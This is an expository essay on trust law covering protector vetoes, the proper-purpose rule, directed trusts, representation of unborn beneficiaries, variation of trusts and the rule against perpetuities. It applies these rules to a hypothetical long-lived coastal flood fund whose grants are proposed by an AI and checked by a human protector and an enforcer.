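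About three weeks after the first Bermuda ruling, Jersey's Royal Court reached the opposite conclusion in the *Piedmont and Riviera* case. The trustees of two family trusts had proposed to distribute all the assets, but the protector would not agree. More than a year later, the trustees produced a revised plan, which the protector accepted. Sir Michael Birt reasoned that founders choose a trusted friend or adviser as protector for his judgement about the family. Testing whether a decision is rational is a lawyer's task, and a court can already do it, so a protector limited to that would be almost redundant.

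Birt also set limits on the protector's role under the wide view. The trustee has to decide first, so the protector doesn't take the decision afresh. The protector may not announce that he will consent only to one plan, since he would then be acting as trustee. He should often approve a proposal that he would not have chosen, if it benefits some of the beneficiaries. When he has doubts, he should explain them, so that the trustee can change the proposal or persuade him.

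In March 2026 the Privy Council unanimously ruled for the wide view. Briggs and Richards began with the ordinary meaning of a consent requirement, which is that the person may refuse for any honest reason unless something restricts him. They did not accept that the founders must have had one of the two roles in mind. They looked for a restriction in fiduciary duties, but these limit a protector's motives and leave him free to weigh the merits. They also could not read an unwritten restriction into the deeds, because it would have had to be either necessary to make the trusts work or too obvious to mention. The trusts worked without it, and experienced judges had disagreed about whether it existed.

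Several clauses in the deeds also made little sense on the narrow view. The trustees needed consent only for a few major decisions, although a check on legality would be useful for every decision. The protectors could abandon their role permanently, which would be odd if the founders had appointed them to prevent unlawful acts. The most telling clause allowed the trustees to go ahead when joint protectors disagreed, as long as they had consulted each protector and considered their opinions. If the protectors' job were to check legality, this clause would allow a payment that one of them believed to be unlawful.

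Deadlock is still the best argument for the narrow view. The Privy Council accepted that the wide view makes deadlock possible, and treated this as something the founders had chosen. It expected trustees and protectors to agree in most cases, but the X Trusts parties had not, and the ruling came nine years after the trustees' first proposals. Courts may not resolve a deadlock either. The law firm Stewarts describes a later Jersey case in which a trustee asked the court to direct a protector to consent or, failing that, to break the deadlock. The court declined, on the principle that it does not normally intervene in such decisions.

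According to Wedlake Bell's *Globally Speaking*, the ruling binds courts in Bermuda and will probably carry great weight elsewhere. Mishcon de Reya's *A blessing and a curse* (2026) suggests that more protectors may now ask a court to approve a veto, as trustees already do with momentous decisions. However, the ruling sets only a default, so a founder can still write the narrow role into the deed.

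### Powers used for the wrong purpose

Under the proper-purpose rule, even a protector or trustee with very wide discretion may use a power only for the purposes for which the founder granted it. A fiduciary who uses a power for another purpose breaks the rule even if they act honestly. The rule matters most when the wording of the deed covers the act, because an act outside the wording would be invalid anyway.

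In *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong*, Richards (2022) applied the rule to a trust linked to Taiwan's Formosa Plastics Group. The group's founders, the brothers YC and YT Wang, set up two Bermuda trusts on the same day in 2001. One was for their children and later descendants and could last 100 years. The other, confusingly named the Wang Family Trust, was a purpose trust meant to support the company and the brothers' charitable aims. The deed of the descendants' trust let the trustee add or exclude anyone as a beneficiary.

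In 2005 the trustee used that power to add the purpose trust's trustee as a beneficiary, exclude all the descendants, and transfer to it all the assets, which were later worth about $560 million. One of YC Wang's sons sued in 2018.

On the facts the court assumed, the trustee had a sympathetic case. Both brothers were alive in 2005 and supported the transfer. They had decided to keep large personal shareholdings, so their children would inherit great wealth anyway and no longer needed a trust to interest them in the company. Grand View, the company that received the assets, argued that the power was deliberately broad so that the trustee could follow what the founders wanted, or would have wanted, over a century. Bermuda's Court of Appeal had agreed.

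The Privy Council accepted that the words of the clause were wide enough, but held the transfer void. Its reasoning ran as follows:

1. The purpose of a power is fixed on the date of the deed. A court works it out from the whole document and the circumstances at that time. A founder's later wishes can guide a trustee in using a power but cannot change what the power is for.
2. This deed was about a family. Descendants were the only people it named as possible recipients during the 100 years, and descendants were also to share whatever remained at the end.
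3. By creating two trusts on one day, the brothers had separated the money meant for their descendants from the money meant for public purposes.
4. The power to add and exclude people therefore existed to further the interests of at least some of the descendants. The trustee could properly have added a widow, a stepchild, or a charity to which a descendant had a moral obligation. It could not replace the whole family.

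The Privy Council recognised a strong presumption that nobody may use a power of amendment to alter the purpose of a trust. The son's lawyers had asked for a stricter rule, that nobody may ever use such a power to destroy a trust's basic character. The Privy Council refused because some founders intend to allow fundamental changes, and their deeds may show this.

Richards also discusses an Australian case that is closer to the coastal fund. In *Re Dyer* (1935), a founder collected donations for a permanent orchestra in Victoria and kept a power to vary the terms. The orchestra was difficult to establish, and the court had to decide whether the income could go to musical associations instead. The judges thought that a power to vary a trust did not include a power to replace it with a different one, especially when other donors had given money for the original purpose.

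Under these cases, a protector with a general power to amend could not turn the coastal fund into a relief scheme for the residents of 2045, even if he acted honestly and the founder had come to favour the idea. But someone would have to bring the case, as an excluded son did in *Grand View* more than twelve years after the transfer. People born after 2100 could not do this, so the enforcer would have to.

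### Directed trusts and the accountability gap

A protector with a veto can stop a trustee from acting. In a directed trust, someone other than the trustee can also give the trustee orders. This person is usually called a trust director, though some deeds use "protector" or "adviser", and the trustee is called a directed trustee. The director might choose every investment while a bank holds the property and executes the trades. Erskine counts 47 American states that authorise the arrangement. It would suit an AI that makes the decisions, because a human director could pass the AI's choices to a bank that had agreed only to carry them out.

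American states disagree about whether a trustee is liable for carrying out a director's improper order, even if the trustee knows the order is improper. Morley and Sitkoff imagine a director who tells the trustee to sell trust property to the director's own spouse at a bargain price. The director has plainly broken any duty he owes, but whether the trustee is also liable for signing the deed of sale depends on the state. The table gives the position Morley and Sitkoff found in 2018.

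| | What the director owes | When the trustee is liable for obeying |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Directed Trust Act | The same duties as a trustee in that position | Wilful misconduct |
| Delaware | Fiduciary duties, unless the deed removes them | Wilful misconduct, narrowly defined |
| South Dakota | Fiduciary duties for investment and distribution advisers; none for protectors unless the deed adds them | Never, if courts read the statute literally |

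Supporters of the South Dakota rule argue that whoever holds a power should bear the duty that goes with it. They say the beneficiaries lose nothing if the bank is exempt, because the founder could have made the director sole trustee, and the beneficiaries would then have had only one person to sue. Opponents reply that the founder chose to have a separate trustee, and that under traditional trust law a trustee must always be accountable to the beneficiaries in some way.

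The committee that drafted the Uniform Act sided with the second argument, partly because it doubted that judges would honour a complete exemption. In *Rollins v Branch Banking & Trust* (2002), a Virginia court excused a directed trustee for not questioning an investment director who had concentrated the portfolio, but held the trustee liable for failing to warn the beneficiaries about the risk. The Act removes that duty to warn. It requires trustees and directors to share information but not to monitor each other. Sixteen jurisdictions had adopted the Act by its fifth anniversary, according to ACTEC Foundation's *Directed Trusts Laws and Related Uniformed Acts*.

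On paper, beneficiaries are slightly better off under the Uniform Act than in an ordinary trust, because the director owes them the same duties a trustee would and the trustee must also avoid wilful misconduct. They are less protected where a state lets the trust deed free the director from fiduciary duty. Delaware allows this, and in 2017 a court there dismissed a complaint against a director on that ground. The Delaware trustee is liable only for malice, fraud or seeking an unconscionable advantage. If a director freed from fiduciary duty approved an AI's trades without reading them and the trustee executed them, the beneficiaries might have nobody to sue for the loss.

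Erskine extends this to a trust whose beneficiaries do not know it exists. The director is not a fiduciary, the deed excuses the trustee, and the AI is not a legal person, so "No one is responsible." This hypothetical worst case depends on several drafting choices at once, and Morley and Sitkoff's doubts about literal readings suggest that some judges would look for a way to avoid that result. But a beneficiary could need years of litigation to find out whether a court would do so. A founder can avoid the problem by choosing a state or country where whoever directs the trustee owes a trustee's duties.

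### A protector for the coastal fund

Suppose that in 2045 the AI proposes to spend $40 million on a sea wall. If the fund had earned 3 per cent a year above inflation and made no earlier grants, it would hold about $175 million in today's money. If the $40 million stayed invested at that rate, it would grow to about $209 million by 2101. A human protector must consent before the trust company can sign the contract.

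On the narrow view, the protector would check that the wall falls within the fund's purpose, that the AI considered the relevant matters, including the needs of people born much later, and that nobody with influence over the decision stands to gain from it. If so, he would have to consent to any wall that a reasonable trustee could choose. An AI that wrote a careful justification for every proposal would rarely fail this test, because reasonable trustees could disagree about almost any sea wall.

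The wide view would require the protector to decide whether building now is good for people born after 2100. He could refuse if he thought the wall mainly protected the property of people alive in 2045, even though a reasonable trustee might build it. He could not insist on a wetland instead. He would need his own engineers and enough time to use them. He would also need to guard against automation bias, which Erskine describes as the tendency to defer to automated systems even when they are wrong. One precaution would be to write down his own assessment of the options before reading the AI's recommendation.

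The coastal fund should adopt the wide role and state it in the deed. The fund already has an enforcer who can challenge unlawful decisions, and a narrow protector would largely duplicate her work. If an AI made a long series of grants that were each defensible but together left too little for later generations, a wide protector could refuse the next one on that ground. One of the usual reasons for the wide role, the protector's knowledge of the founder's family, does not apply because the fund will outlive everyone who knew the founder.

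The role is realistic only if it covers few decisions, so the deed might require consent for grants above $5 million, changes to the investment policy and replacement of the AI model. The protector should be a fiduciary with a duty to the fund's purpose. Not every power is equally safe in his hands:

| Power | Main danger | Safer terms |
|---|---|---|
| Veto a large grant | Deadlock while the sea rises | Written reasons; an independent engineer decides after 90 days |
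| Suspend the AI | The fund stops working | 60 days at most; the trust company makes essential payments |
| Dismiss the trust company | He picks a compliant successor | Stated causes only; someone else chooses the replacement |
| Change the governing law | The fund escapes its enforcer | A veto only, with no power to order a move |
| Amend the terms | He rewrites the purpose | Administrative terms only, after notice to the enforcer |
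| Give up his powers or name his successor | The check disappears or passes to a friend | No such power |

A veto is the safest of these powers because the money stays in the fund if the protector uses it badly. It can still do harm by delaying a project, since a wall built ten years late may be useless. Dismissal and amendment can do lasting damage, so the protector should hold them only in limited forms, and any change to the trust's purpose should require court approval.

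The deed also has to provide for a vacancy in the protector's office. Under the X Trusts rule, the AI could spend freely whenever the office was empty. The coastal fund should freeze large grants, except for urgent repairs, until a new protector takes over. The enforcer should not act as protector, even temporarily, because she might later have to sue over a grant she had approved.

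## How the law speaks for people not yet born

The founder of the coastal fund could have named people born after 2100 as its beneficiaries, within whatever time limit the law allowed. Family trusts have included unborn beneficiaries for centuries, so judges and legislators have had to decide who may argue for such people in court, who may agree on their behalf to changes to the trust, and how a trustee should divide money between them and the living.

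### How a trust can include someone unborn

An interest in a trust is vested if its owner already has the right to it, even if he must wait for the money. It is contingent if it depends on something that may never happen. Suppose a trust pays its income to a widow for life and then gives the capital to her son. The son's interest is vested from the start, and if he dies before her, his interest passes under his will. If the trust also requires him to reach 30, his interest is contingent until he does. An unborn person's interest is always contingent, since it depends at least on that person being born.

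The trust in *Sally West & Anor v Elizabeth Ann Bullivant*, an English case, held half of a fund for a woman for life and then for those of her children who reached 21. A daughter was only a possible beneficiary before she was born, and gained a share of her own at 21, while her mother was still alive. The wording was less clear in *Barclays Bank Trust Co Ltd v McDougall and Others* (2000), where a grandchild had reached 21 but died childless before the trust period ended, and the court had to decide whether his interest had vested. It ruled that once a deed appears to give a vested interest, only clear words can make it contingent.

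A founder can also leave property to a class, such as "my grandchildren", without knowing who will belong to it. The 7th Earl of Lonsdale did this in the trust behind *Womble Bond Dickinson (Trust Corporation) Ltd & Ors v Glenn & Ors*, whose beneficiaries include his present and future grandchildren. Each new member may reduce everyone else's share. Unless the deed provides otherwise, English courts usually close such a class to new members once its first member can demand a share, so that trustees can pay it. If the coastal fund promised shares of money to people born after 2100, anyone born after the first of them qualified might get nothing. The founder would do better to promise protection from flooding, which people can enjoy without dividing it.

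### When living beneficiaries can end a trust

The rule in *Saunders v Vautier* (1841) lets beneficiaries overrule a founder. In that case, which the Manitoba Law Reform Commission's *Report on the Rule in Saunders v. Vautier* (1975) examines, a man left East India stock in trust for his great-nephew, who was to receive it at 25. The great-nephew asked for it at 21 and got it. Nobody else had a claim to the stock, so the delay protected only him.

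Later courts applied the same reasoning to groups. If the beneficiaries are all adults of sound mind, together own the whole trust and all agree, they can end it and divide the property. They do not need a court's approval, as Ireland's Law Reform Commission's *Report on the Variation of Trusts* (2000) explains. American courts, however, have generally refused since *Claflin v Claflin* (1889) to end a trust early if this would defeat an important purpose of the founder, even when every beneficiary agrees.

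A single possible unborn beneficiary blocks the English rule, because that person owns part of the trust and cannot consent. Suppose a trust divides $30,000 among a man's children when they reach 30, and the share of any child who dies earlier goes to that child's children. The Alberta Law Reform Institute (2023) points out that such a substitution clause will probably prevent early termination, because the grandchildren are likely to be too young to consent. Grandchildren not yet born cannot consent either. A power to add beneficiaries has the same effect, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Saunders v Vautier, Rusnano and the recent amendment to Article 43*. This was the prevailing view in England, and Jersey has amended its statute to settle the point.

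If the coastal fund had beneficiaries, the living residents could not vote themselves the money in 2045, however many of them agreed. The same restriction would also stop them from making sensible changes, unless someone could act for the people not yet born.

### Who can argue for them

A court's order may not bind people whose interests nobody represented, so a family could settle a dispute and face the same claim again from a child born ten years later. One solution is a guardian ad litem, someone the court appoints to protect another person's interests in a particular lawsuit. The guardian investigates, argues for the absent people and leaves when the case ends.

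Another method is virtual representation, in which a living person with the same interest speaks for the unborn and binds them to the result. If a trust will eventually go to all of a woman's children in equal shares, an adult daughter who challenges the trustee's fees also protects any brother or sister born later. The Maine Legislature's *Representation by person having substantially identical interest* allows this only to the extent that the two people have no conflict of interest. The Colorado Bar Association describes a related rule that lets a parent without a conflict represent an unborn child.

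The law firm PTM Trust and Estate Law notes that Florida's statute does not define a "substantially identical" interest. According to the official comment on the Uniform Trust Code, the model for these statutes, the interests have to match on the particular question in dispute. Someone who expects to inherit may be able to represent those who would inherit in his place when they all need to check the trustee's report, but not on whether to end the trust, because he would take the money and they would lose their chance of it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Representation by person having substantially identical interest* relaxes the test by accepting a "substantially similar" interest if there is no material conflict.

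A resident of the coastal city in 2045 would be a good representative for a person born in 2101 on some questions, since both lose if the trust company overcharges or a contractor builds a bad wall. But their interests differ on when to spend the money, because she gains from a wall that lasts 40 years and he doesn't. Nobody alive in 2045 shares his interest in waiting, so a court would need to appoint someone with no personal stake.

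The choice of appointee also matters. According to an article on the legal website JD Supra, the Uniform Trust Code provides for a "representative", whose role differs from that of a guardian ad litem. A representative can agree to a settlement outside court and may consider the general benefit to living members of the family. Considering that benefit makes sense when the representative acts for a child who will grow up in the family. In the coastal fund, the same rule would let the advocate for people born after 2100 give weight to the wishes of living residents, whose interests compete with those of the people the advocate represents.

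### Consent from a judge

An advocate can argue for the unborn, but someone must also be able to consent to changes on their behalf. In *Chapman v Chapman* (1954), a family wanted to rearrange its trusts to avoid tax. All the adults agreed, but the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to consent for the children because there was no real dispute to settle. If benefit to a child were the test, a court could override a founder who was alive and protesting. Lord Simonds thought this would be "a strange way for a court of conscience to execute a trust".

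Parliament gave judges the missing power four years later. The *Variation of Trusts Act 1958* (1958) works as follows:

1. Somebody proposes an arrangement that changes the trust or ends it.
2. Adults with definite interests must decide for themselves, and the judge cannot consent for them.
3. The judge may approve the arrangement on behalf of children, "any person unborn" and certain people whom nobody can yet identify.
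4. The arrangement must benefit each person for whom the judge gives approval, with one exception for a type of trust that protects people from their own extravagance.
5. Even then, the judge may refuse.

Jersey has a similar rule. Under both rules, the judge supplies the consent that an absent person cannot give, which completes the unanimous agreement that *Saunders v Vautier* requires. *The Variation of Trusts* (2017), by the barristers' chambers XXIV Old Buildings, discusses both and stresses that the judge does not rewrite the trust.

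*Goulding v James* (1996) concerned such an arrangement that went against the founder's wishes. Violet Froud had left the income of her estate to her daughter June for life. The capital would then go to June's son Marcus once he reached 40, or to his children if he died too soon. Froud distrusted June's husband and thought Marcus too unsettled to handle the money. After Froud died, June and Marcus proposed to take 45 per cent each at once and put the remaining 10 per cent in trust for Marcus's future children. An actuary valued those children's existing interest at 1.85 per cent of the estate, because they would probably inherit nothing.

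The first judge refused to approve the plan because it defeated Froud's purpose, but the Court of Appeal approved it. June and Marcus were adults and could dispose of their own interests as they liked. The court had to consent only for the unborn children, who would do much better under the new plan, and Froud's worries about June and Marcus were irrelevant to that decision. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Interactive key cases*, the founder's intention matters only so far as it relates to the interest of the person for whom the court is consenting. Ireland's Law Reform Commission took much the same position when proposing a similar statute.

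A founder's wishes had carried more weight in *In re Steed* (1960). A man had left property in a protective trust because he feared that its beneficiary would give it to her relatives. She asked the court to remove the protection. The only absent person whose consent she needed was a husband she might marry one day, whom the judges called a "spectral spouse". The judges refused her request because the founder's fear was still justified. The Act did not require the change to benefit this imaginary husband, so they had little to weigh against the founder's purpose.

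### How courts judge benefit

According to XXIV Old Buildings, a court should ask whether each person benefits individually, and may take the risks a reasonable adult would take. It can count benefits other than money, such as avoiding a family quarrel. In *Re Weston's Settlement Trusts* (1968), a family wanted to move its trusts and its children to Jersey for tax reasons. The court refused, preferring that the children grow up in England. Lord Denning said the court's function was "to protect those who cannot protect themselves". The judge in *Re Van Gruisen's Will Trusts* (1964) looked beyond the actuary's figures to what each side gained and how strong its bargaining position was.

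That last factor might have mattered in *Goulding*. June and Marcus could not take the capital without the unborn children's consent, so an adult in the children's position could have held out for more than 10 per cent. He could also have refused any offer out of respect for his great-grandmother's wishes. A court cannot know whether an unborn person would do either. It can only judge whether the offer is good for him and, if it is, treat him as consenting.

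Courts can also accept a very slight "benefit" to the unborn. *BC Supreme Court approves early termination of family trust* (Dino 2023) describes *Molnar v Molnar* (2023), in which a father in British Columbia had set up a retirement trust for his son Michael, who had been badly injured in a car accident. Michael was 62 and wanted the money 12 years early. An unborn child could inherit only if Michael and his own son both died before the payment date and left a child. The judge thought this extremely unlikely, and found that "a prudent adult motivated by intelligent self-interest" would accept the change. The judge also counted the family benefit of supporting a grandfather in retirement, but the trust would have paid such a child only if the grandfather, Michael, had already died.

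In *Swan & ors v Gibbs & ors* (2020), reported by Law Journals, a court considered an arrangement as a whole and approved it although a theoretical unborn child would lose an interest. The judge in *A v B* (2016) went further, letting trustees remove a large class of distant relatives from three trusts without seeking the adults' consent or examining each unborn person's benefit. XXIV Old Buildings criticise the decision, which seems to have been the first to reduce the statutory protection because a class was large and remote. They also warn that judges rarely hear opposing arguments in these cases, because trustees usually stay neutral and the people proposing a change may have persuaded relatives to keep quiet. *Molnar* was an exception, since the executors of the father's estate opposed Michael.

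An AI steward could wrongly infer from these cases that it can give less weight to people born far in the future. The unborn people in *Molnar* were remote because they would probably never inherit. If the coastal city survives, people will almost certainly be born there after 2100, so they are remote only in time.

An actuary's valuation can hide this difference. At 3 per cent growth a year, the $100 million fund would reach $918 million by 2101, which is worth about $24 million in 2026 if discounted at 5 per cent a year. The residents of 2026 might therefore offer to reserve $30 million for later generations, spend the other $70 million, and claim that everyone gained. But $30 million growing at 3 per cent would reach only about $275 million by 2101. The apparent benefit arises only because the discount rate is higher than the return the fund can earn.

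### Impartiality between generations

Most conflicts between generations never reach a judge, because trustees settle them through investment and spending decisions. The duty of impartiality governs those decisions but leaves trustees wide discretion, because it does not require equal treatment.

*Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1992) shows how hard it is for a later generation to win a claim against a trustee. A trust worth about £54,000 in 1922 was worth about £269,000 when the founder's granddaughter inherited it in 1986. She argued that a competent bank would have made it worth more than £1 million. The Court of Appeal agreed that the bank had misunderstood its investment powers and failed to review the portfolio properly. But she lost because she could not prove that better management would have left her with more.

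Suppose the coastal fund earned 3 per cent a year above inflation on its $100 million and began making grants at once. The table compares three spending rates a trustee might choose, with amounts in today's money.

| Share of the fund spent each year | Growth after payouts | Grants in the first year | Fund after 100 years | Grants in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | $2 million | $270 million | $5.4 million |
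| 3% | 0% | $3 million | $100 million | $3 million |
| 4% | −1% | $4 million | $37 million | $1.5 million |

The highest rate pays more than the middle one for about 29 years, which is roughly how long the adults who chose it would care about the payments. After a century, the lowest rate leaves more than seven times as much money as the highest.

The middle rate keeps the value of each year's grants the same, but it may not be impartial. If the population doubled, each resident's share would halve, and a rising sea could make the same protection far more expensive. But a wall built early might prevent damage that no later spending could repair, in which case 4 per cent could be best for everyone. An honest trustee could defend any of these rates with a plausible forecast, so a court would struggle to call one of them a breach. Residents would complain about low spending straight away, while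 the people harmed by high spending could not complain for decades, so a steward that responded to complaints would gradually spend too much.

### People whose existence depends on the decision

Legal tests of benefit normally compare how the same person would fare with and without a change. That comparison fails over a century. If the AI builds a sea wall in 2045, families who would otherwise have left will stay, and people will meet different partners and have children at different times. By 2101 the city could contain almost none of the people who would have lived there without the wall. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A child born into a badly protected city cannot say that a better policy would have improved her life, because under that policy she would never have existed.

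Trust law rarely faces this difficulty directly, because courts consider whoever may come to fit a description such as "grandchild". The coastal fund could likewise compare how well different policies would protect whoever lived in the city in 2101. Many people would find that standard sensible, since a flooded home is bad for whoever lives in it. A purpose such as keeping the city habitable works this way without naming any individuals.

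But the standard does not settle how many people there should be. The AI could make the average resident safer by paying half the city to move inland, and people born elsewhere could not complain on behalf of residents who never existed. Families face a smaller version of this problem. Michael Molnar told the court that he did not plan to have or adopt more children, so he had some control over whether the people whose money he wanted would ever exist. The founder would have to state how large a city the fund should protect, because the AI's decisions would help determine the city's size.

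### What the coastal fund's steward could learn

The coastal fund is a purpose trust, so it has no beneficiaries who could end it under *Saunders v Vautier* or on whose behalf a judge could consent. Its founder can still write similar protections into the deed. The deed should require the trust company, in any dispute over when to spend money, to ask the court for an independent advocate for people born after 2100. The fund would pay the advocate, who would owe nothing to current residents. The enforcer monitors the fund continuously, but she may have approved of the spending that the advocate needs to challenge.

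The AI could also learn some habits from these rules. Before each large grant, it should estimate the effects on residents in 2101, 2150 and 2200 separately, so that a gain to one group does not hide a loss to another. It should distinguish people who may never exist from people who are merely far away in time. It should discount future money at a rate no higher than the fund's expected return. When living residents would receive the money, it should treat their agreement as weak evidence for the grant.

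The AI could not learn from them what people born in 2101 would choose. Those people might prefer a smaller, safer city, or money to move elsewhere, and no court has ever heard from the unborn people for whom it gave consent. The AI also could not learn how much hardship residents should accept in 2045 for their successors. The founder has to answer that question in the deed, at least roughly, or the AI will decide it when it spends the money.

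From about 2119, adults born after 2100 could speak for themselves. The deed should require the AI to consult them, but it should also keep the independent advocate, because those adults would have their own reasons to spend money that people born in 2180 might need.

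## How long a trust may last

Under the terms suggested for the coastal fund, its AI would start consulting adults born after 2100 when the fund was 93 years old, in about 2119. For most of the last three centuries, few private founders could plan so far ahead. The rule against perpetuities limits how far into the future a founder may leave ownership of property undecided. Many American states have abolished it since the 1980s, largely to attract trust business, and England has replaced its old limit with a fixed term. A founder can now often choose how long a trust lasts. That choice is harder when the steward is an AI, because the old rule measured time by human lives.

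### The rule and three gifts

In its common-law form, the rule against perpetuities makes an interest in property void unless it is certain, from the start, to vest or fail no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive when the founder created it. If the gift is in a will, the period starts at the founder's death. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, explain that this period was meant to let a founder provide for anyone he might have known, and for the next generation until it grew up.

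The official notes to England's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* give examples of a valid gift and a void one. In the valid example, a founder's will leaves property to the first of Anna's children to reach 21. Anna is alive when the founder dies. She cannot have children after her own death, so any child of hers who reaches 21 will do so within 21 years of her death (the rule allows extra time for pregnancy). The gift is valid even if Anna has no children when the founder dies.

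Now suppose the will favours the first of Anna's children to become a doctor, none of whom is a doctor yet. Anna might have a daughter after the founder's death and die when the girl was ten. The daughter might qualify at 40, by which time everyone alive at the founder's death might have been dead for more than 21 years. Because this could happen, the gift is void from the start, even if Anna's eldest son is about to finish medical school.

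The "fertile octogenarian" shows how far judges took this reasoning. A will leaves money to the first of Mary's grandchildren to reach 21. Mary is 80, her two children are alive, and no grandchild has reached 21. In reality every grandchild will be a child of one of those two, so the gift is bound to vest or fail in time. But the common law presumed that a person of any age could have a child. Mary might have a third child after the founder's death, and that child's son or daughter might turn 21 too late, so the gift was void.

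The people whose lives set the limit did not have to benefit from the trust. English lawyers wrote "royal lives clauses", which might end a trust 21 years after the death of the last of Queen Victoria's descendants who were alive when it began. American professors imagined choosing a dozen healthy babies from long-lived families, which would let a trust last about a century. Wellington Burt, a Michigan timber baron who died in 1919, used the lives of his own family. The Faculty Lounge's *Remote Descendants and the Real Beneficiaries of Long-Term Trusts* (2011) describes his will, which held back his fortune until 21 years after his grandchildren's deaths. His descendants received it about nine decades after he died.

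### From the Duke of Norfolk to Thellusson

The rule goes back to the *Duke of Norfolk's Case* of 1682. The Earl of Arundel's eldest son, Thomas, was mentally incapacitated, so the next son, Henry, might one day inherit Thomas's property. The Earl gave Henry other land, on terms that would pass it to a younger son, Charles, if Henry did inherit. Lord Nottingham upheld Charles's interest, which could take effect only within the lifetimes of people already alive. He set no outer limit but suggested that judges would find one "when any inconvenience appears" (Waggoner 2014, *Congress Promotes Perpetual Trusts*). Judges built the modern rule case by case, and the Harvard professor John Chipman Gray put it into its standard form in the 1880s.

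A founder can also keep money out of people's hands by ordering the trustees to save the income. Peter Thellusson, a rich merchant who died in 1797, left most of his estate to accumulate until the last of nine male descendants who survived him had died, when the whole sum would go to his oldest male descendant. *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* (Sitkoff 2005) recounts the family's challenge, *Thellusson v Woodford*. The House of Lords upheld the will in 1805. It held that a founder could save income for as long as he could postpone ownership, and that this gift was valid because it would vest at the end of lives already in being.

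By then Parliament had already passed an Act, in 1800, restricting later founders to a few short periods of saving, such as the founder's own life or the 21 years after his death. One well-known estimate had Thellusson's £600,000 growing to between £19 million and £38.4 million, and people had feared that private fortunes of that size might threaten the power of the Crown.

When Thellusson's trust ended in 1856, it held less than £1 million, which implies growth of under 0.9 per cent a year. Sitkoff attributes such slow growth to trustees' fees, the cost of court supervision, and investment law that favoured bonds and mortgages. Over 200 years, $1 million would become about $17 billion at 5 per cent a year, but only about $370 million at 3 per cent.

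When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 to each of two charitable trusts, one for Boston and one for Philadelphia, under a 200-year plan. Each trust was to save its income for a century, spend most of the money, then save for another century. By 1990 Boston's trust had grown to less than $5 million, and Philadelphia's to less than half that. The law allowed these trusts because charities are exempt from the rule against perpetuities. A Texan later left property to accumulate for 346 years and then fund a million-dollar trust for every American adult. In 2004 a court ruled that this purpose was not charitable and that the gift broke the rule.

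In 2009 England abolished its limits on how long private trusts can accumulate income, but it kept one for charities, normally 21 years. If the coastal fund were an English charity, it would usually have to stop saving its income in 2047. In the United States, a trust can usually accumulate income for as long as the perpetuities period. Sitkoff warns that this separate limit may survive in states that have abolished the rule against perpetuities, so a trust there could last for ever but might have to stop saving its income after about a century.

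### Wait-and-see, fixed terms and abolition

In the 1950s W. Barton Leach, another Harvard professor, attacked the rule for destroying sensible gifts because of absurd possibilities. He proposed "wait and see", under which a court considers what actually happens and strikes down a gift only when it can no longer vest in time. The gift to the first of Anna's children to become a doctor would then fail only if none qualified within 21 years of her death.

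England adopted wait-and-see in 1964 and let founders choose a fixed period of up to 80 years instead of one measured by lives. Its *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* replaced both periods with a single 125-year period for new trusts. In the United States, the Uniform Statutory Rule of 1986 upheld gifts that satisfied the common-law test and gave all others 90 years to vest. Waggoner, who drafted it, describes 90 years as a conservative approximation of a lifetime plus 21 years. More than half the states enacted the rule.

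These periods would make a large difference if the coastal fund promised money to individuals born after 2100. At common law the promise would be void, because everyone alive in 2026 might die before 2080, more than 21 years before the first beneficiary was born. The American 90-year period would protect rights that vested by 2116, and the English period would protect rights that vested by 2151, but neither would cover anyone born in 2180.

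Many American states then went much further. Waggoner's list from 2014 has 19 states and the District of Columbia with no limit, and another eight that allowed between 360 and 1,000 years. Florida has since moved from 360 years to 1,000, and Minnesota now allows 500 years, according to the law firm Gislason's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota*. The states that compete hardest for trust business have these limits:

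| Longest private trust | States |
|---|---|
| No limit | Alaska, Delaware (except for land), New Hampshire, South Dakota |
| 1,000 years | Florida, Wyoming |
| 365 years | Nevada |
| 360 years | Tennessee |

A statute that permits perpetual trusts may not be enough, because some state constitutions forbid perpetuities. Horowitz and Sitkoff argue in *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts* that courts in those states may not recognise a perpetual trust, even one set up elsewhere. They read the bans as aimed at the entail, an old device that kept land within one family line, and think a perpetual trust serves the same purpose.

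### Vesting and duration

A purpose trust may still be limited to a short duration after a law abolishes the rule against perpetuities. That rule controls when people's interests vest, and a purpose has no beneficiary whose interest could vest. Judges therefore developed a separate limit on how long a purpose trust may last. Crown (2009), in *Private Purpose Trusts and the Rule Against Perpetuities*, calls this limit the rule against inalienability and doubts whether Singapore's perpetuities reforms apply to it. New South Wales' *Perpetuities Act 1984* defines it under the name "rule against perpetual trusts".

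The vesting rule limits the length of a family trust only indirectly. Once the period has passed, everyone with a claim is known, and they can agree to end the trust. A trust for a pure purpose has no such people to end it, so the law has to set an end date.

England's 125-year limit does not apply to non-charitable purpose trusts. Section 18 of the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* keeps the older limit for them, which is a life in being plus 21 years, or 21 years alone if there is no relevant life. In states that follow the Uniform Trust Code, the limit is usually 21 years, as in Vermont's statute *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*. Delaware and South Dakota have no limit for purpose trusts, and Delaware amended its purpose-trust statute again in 2025, according to the bank Northern Trust.

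Removing the time limit does not make a purpose trust easier to run. The Oregon State Bar (2025) observes that states which lifted the Uniform Trust Code's restrictions still did not give business owners a framework for governing one. A trust meant to last for centuries needs that framework more than one limited to 21 years.

### How states competed for trust money

Tax explains much of the rush to abolish the rule. The United States taxes large estates at death, but before 1986 a founder could leave property in trust for a daughter for life, then a granddaughter for life, and no estate tax was due when either died. Congress responded with a generation-skipping transfer tax, but gave each founder an exemption, originally $1 million and now $15 million. A trust funded within the exemption stays exempt however much it grows, for as long as state law lets it last. Congress relied on the states'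 perpetuities rules to end such trusts eventually. Banks and estate lawyers then lobbied the states to remove those rules and promoted dynasty trusts, which are designed to serve a family for many generations, in some places forever.

Sitkoff and Schanzenbach measured how much trust money states attracted by abolishing the rule against perpetuities. Using the annual reports that banks and other trustees filed with federal regulators from 1985 to 2003, they compared the change in trust assets in each state that abolished the rule with the change over the same years in states that had not. This method removes the effects of national changes, such as a rising stock market, and of lasting differences between states. They also controlled for population, income and other changes in trust law.

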